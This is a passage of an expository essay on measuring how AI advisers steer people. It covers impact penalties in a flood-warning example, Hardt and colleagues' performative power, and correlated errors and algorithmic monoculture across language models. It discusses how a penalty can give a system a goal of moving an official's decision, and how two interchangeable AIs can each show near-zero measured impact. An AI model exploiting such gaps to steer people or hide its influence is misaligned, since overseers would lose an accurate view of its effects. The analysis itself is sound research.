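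The rule also depends on people having a settled view, and some may not have one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes users who asked an AI system what to say before nearly every message to a romantic interest, sent its text with few or no changes, and came straight back for the next one. Such a user might endorse each message separately and still be dismayed to learn that he had written almost none of them himself.

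A designer could go further and penalise the distance between the official's decision and the one she would make if fully informed. Suppose an informed official would evacuate with probability 0.95. The accurate answer then gets a penalty of 0.05, the slanted one 0.85 and the false one 0.9, which is the right order. But silence gets 0.75, so the system can now reduce its penalty by moving her towards a particular decision, which gives it a goal in the outside world.

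The steering rule measures what the system could do rather than what it did. An adviser that may give either the hedged answer or the plain one can shift the probability of her decision by 60 percentage points, although both answers are accurate. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10% and 90% would each come true, the choice of forecast changes the probability of a run by 80 points. Designers can remove this discretion and still let the system answer by fixing the choice in a written rule, as in the Scientist AI design.

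The score is the same whether the system uses its discretion to save the city or to flood it. It is zero when only one answer is acceptable, however many lives depend on that answer. A false answer also doesn't change the score as long as checkers can recognise it as false, so this rule needs a separate test of accuracy.

Counting every effect and counting none are the only options that require no judgement about which influence is acceptable, and both handle the flood example badly. Every other option requires someone to decide what is manipulative, what an informed person would endorse or which answers are acceptable, so each faces Yudkowsky's problem again. The problem may be smaller in this form, since hydrologists could probably agree on what an honest flood warning must mention, even though nobody can list every harm that a powerful system might do.

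### The power to steer a population

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of steering for a whole population. They designed it for investigations of digital platforms, where ordinary measures of market power, such as prices and market shares, often don't fit. A firm's *performative power* is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

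U is the set of people who deal with the firm, |U| is their number, and the sum runs over each person u. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as releasing a different model. The data point z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) what u would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart these are, and E takes the average over chance. "Sup" gives the largest effect of any action in F (strictly, the smallest number that no action's effect exceeds).

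Suppose 1,000 officials use a flood service that currently gives hedged answers, and z(u) is the probability that an official evacuates. Three hundred of them react like the official in the example, and the rest follow a fixed plan regardless of the service's answers. Switching to plain answers would change z(u) by 0.6 for each of the 300 and leave it unchanged for the rest, so P is at least 0.18.

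The formula adds up distances, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel. If a chatbot moved half its users two points to the left and the other half two points to the right, the average opinion would stay the same, but P would be at least two points. An experiment that compared only average opinions would not detect these shifts.

To estimate P, an investigator has to choose the population, the actions, the data to record about each person and the measure of distance. She then has to estimate the causal effect of at least one action, from an experiment or sometimes from existing records. The effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. She doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve or who its competitors are.

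Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per appearance, so P is at least 0.0048. This was a 21% increase over the second position, where advertisements got about 0.023 clicks per appearance.

An effect on a firm's own users also has to be scaled down to the population of interest. In a thought experiment, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that Google supplies 80% of a shopping site's search referrals, and that 70% of those come while the site is in the top two results. An online experiment had found that consistently moving a result down could divert up to 66% of the clicks on the top result. They reduce this by a fifth to allow for the second position. The share of traffic that Google could influence is then

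0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%.

The persuasion experiments are more informative on this measure. Researchers told the models to persuade, and a company could give its own model the same instruction, so that instruction belongs in F. GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. If 5% of a country's adults would hold such a conversation and react like the paid participants, the company would have the power to shift average opinion across the whole country by at least about 0.6 points.

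This scaling assumes that the answer one person gets doesn't affect what another person does. Hardt and colleagues consider this reasonable for clicks on advertisements. The assumption fails in a bank run, where depositors react to each other's withdrawals, and in a flood if residents leave when they see their neighbours packing. When it fails, a small experiment could greatly understate the effect of changing everyone's answers at once, or overstate it, as when drivers all take the same shortcut and congest it.

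High performative power isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Hardt and colleagues write that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts", and they see the measure as a way to flag situations that deserve a closer look. A flood service that every official trusts has high performative power, and a city might well want it to have that power.

In one simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to personalise increases it further. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero because users go wherever they get better terms. This is encouraging for concerns about a company deliberately steering its users, but competition doesn't help if the competing systems make the same mistakes.

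### Small shifts and shared errors

Performative power is an average per person, so judging whether it would change a collective result requires multiplying it by the number of people and comparing the total with the margin. Suppose a million people consult AI advisers before a referendum, and each answer contains a slight error that moves the reader's chance of voting yes by one percentage point, up or down. No reader could detect this, and it hardly matters for a single vote.

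If the errors are independent and as likely to go one way as the other, they mostly cancel, and the typical net change is 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10 votes. If all the readers get the same error, the change is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 votes. A proposal that would have lost by 15,000 votes then wins by 5,000, since each vote that moves from no to yes changes the margin by two.

Errors don't have to be identical for this to happen. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

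σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding more people shrinks the second term but does not change the first. With a correlation of only 0.1, the typical change in the referendum is about 3,200 votes. That is roughly a third of the 10,000 votes from a fully shared error, and more than 300 times the 10 votes from independent errors.

Shared errors can also make a very large disaster more likely without changing the expected number of deaths. Suppose 100 cities face floods, each adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly returning "stay put", and each such mistake kills 480 people. The expected number of deaths is 480 whether the mistakes are independent or shared. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more cities get the wrong answer is less than one in ten million. If all the cities use the same model and any mistake it makes is repeated everywhere, there is a 1% chance that 48,000 people die. A rule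 that scores each answer separately, or considers only expected deaths, treats these situations as equal, even though the difference matters if rescue services can help two cities but not a hundred.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm, or of several that behave alike, *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a second set, which mostly had ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

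Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have excluded about 0.3%. Part of this gap is justified, since an applicant who suits the job badly should rank low at every firm. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of such exclusion. Models are also alike in more than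 their mistakes. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models' choices were substantially more alike than people's when neither had any incentive to agree or disagree.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what such figures mean, because even independent models will fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty, using a method from educational testing, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

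However, the method infers a question's difficulty from how often the models fail it. If all the models share a blind spot, the method attributes their shared failures to difficulty, so monoculture becomes harder to measure as it gets stronger. OpenAI's models appeared uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models.

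This dispute matters less than it seems for adding up effects on readers, because a mistake that every model makes on a hard question cancels out no better than one they make because of similar training. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Switching between companies can help with a flaw that only some models have, but not with a question they all get wrong because it is hard.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts, which are closer to the flood case. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind current models, 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, consulting all three is worth about as much as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of such models.)

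That correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is recorded as 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. Under this definition, two forecasters who always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no bias beyond a lack of information.

Spiro also looked for the models' influence on people. He checked whether Metaculus forecasters had moved towards what the models would predict, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had, but not detectably more than their general movement towards the correct answer would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models,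 so they had little reason to defer to them, and a tired official on the night of a flood might be easier to sway.

### The case for a shared system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. Their main example is hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten.

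That argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and there is no such limit on the number of cities that can wrongly stay put. Their discussion of information carries over better. They describe a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each gain by switching from a private algorithm to a more accurate shared one, yet together hire worse people than if both had kept their own. Independent judgements bring in more information, even when each is less accurate. The same could happen to cities if each sensibly bought the best flood model and nobody was left with a different opinion.

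Hedden and Raghavan accept that this objection has some force but don't think it is decisive. People make correlated errors too, because they share a culture and read the same things. A town hall that replaces its hydrologist with a chatbot may be exchanging one widespread bias for another, so the right comparison is with the errors officials would have shared anyway. A single system could also combine many algorithms and do at least as well as the separate ones, though Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether this is practical.

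Combining models would help more if their errors were less alike. When the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of models removes at most 23% of the error's variance. The remaining error would still affect every city that relied on the combined system.

Similar models also undermine the usual way of measuring a system's own impact, which is to compare outcomes with and without it. Yudkowsky credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that two AIs able to take over each other's tasks may both appear to have almost no impact, because switching off either one changes nothing. Suppose the official would consult a second chatbot if the first were unavailable, and both would return the same false "stay put". Each chatbot would then have a measured impact of zero, even though having both rather than neither raises the expected number of deaths by 72. To find the joint effect, an investigator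 would need to observe officials who consult no such model, and they will become rarer as more people use these models.
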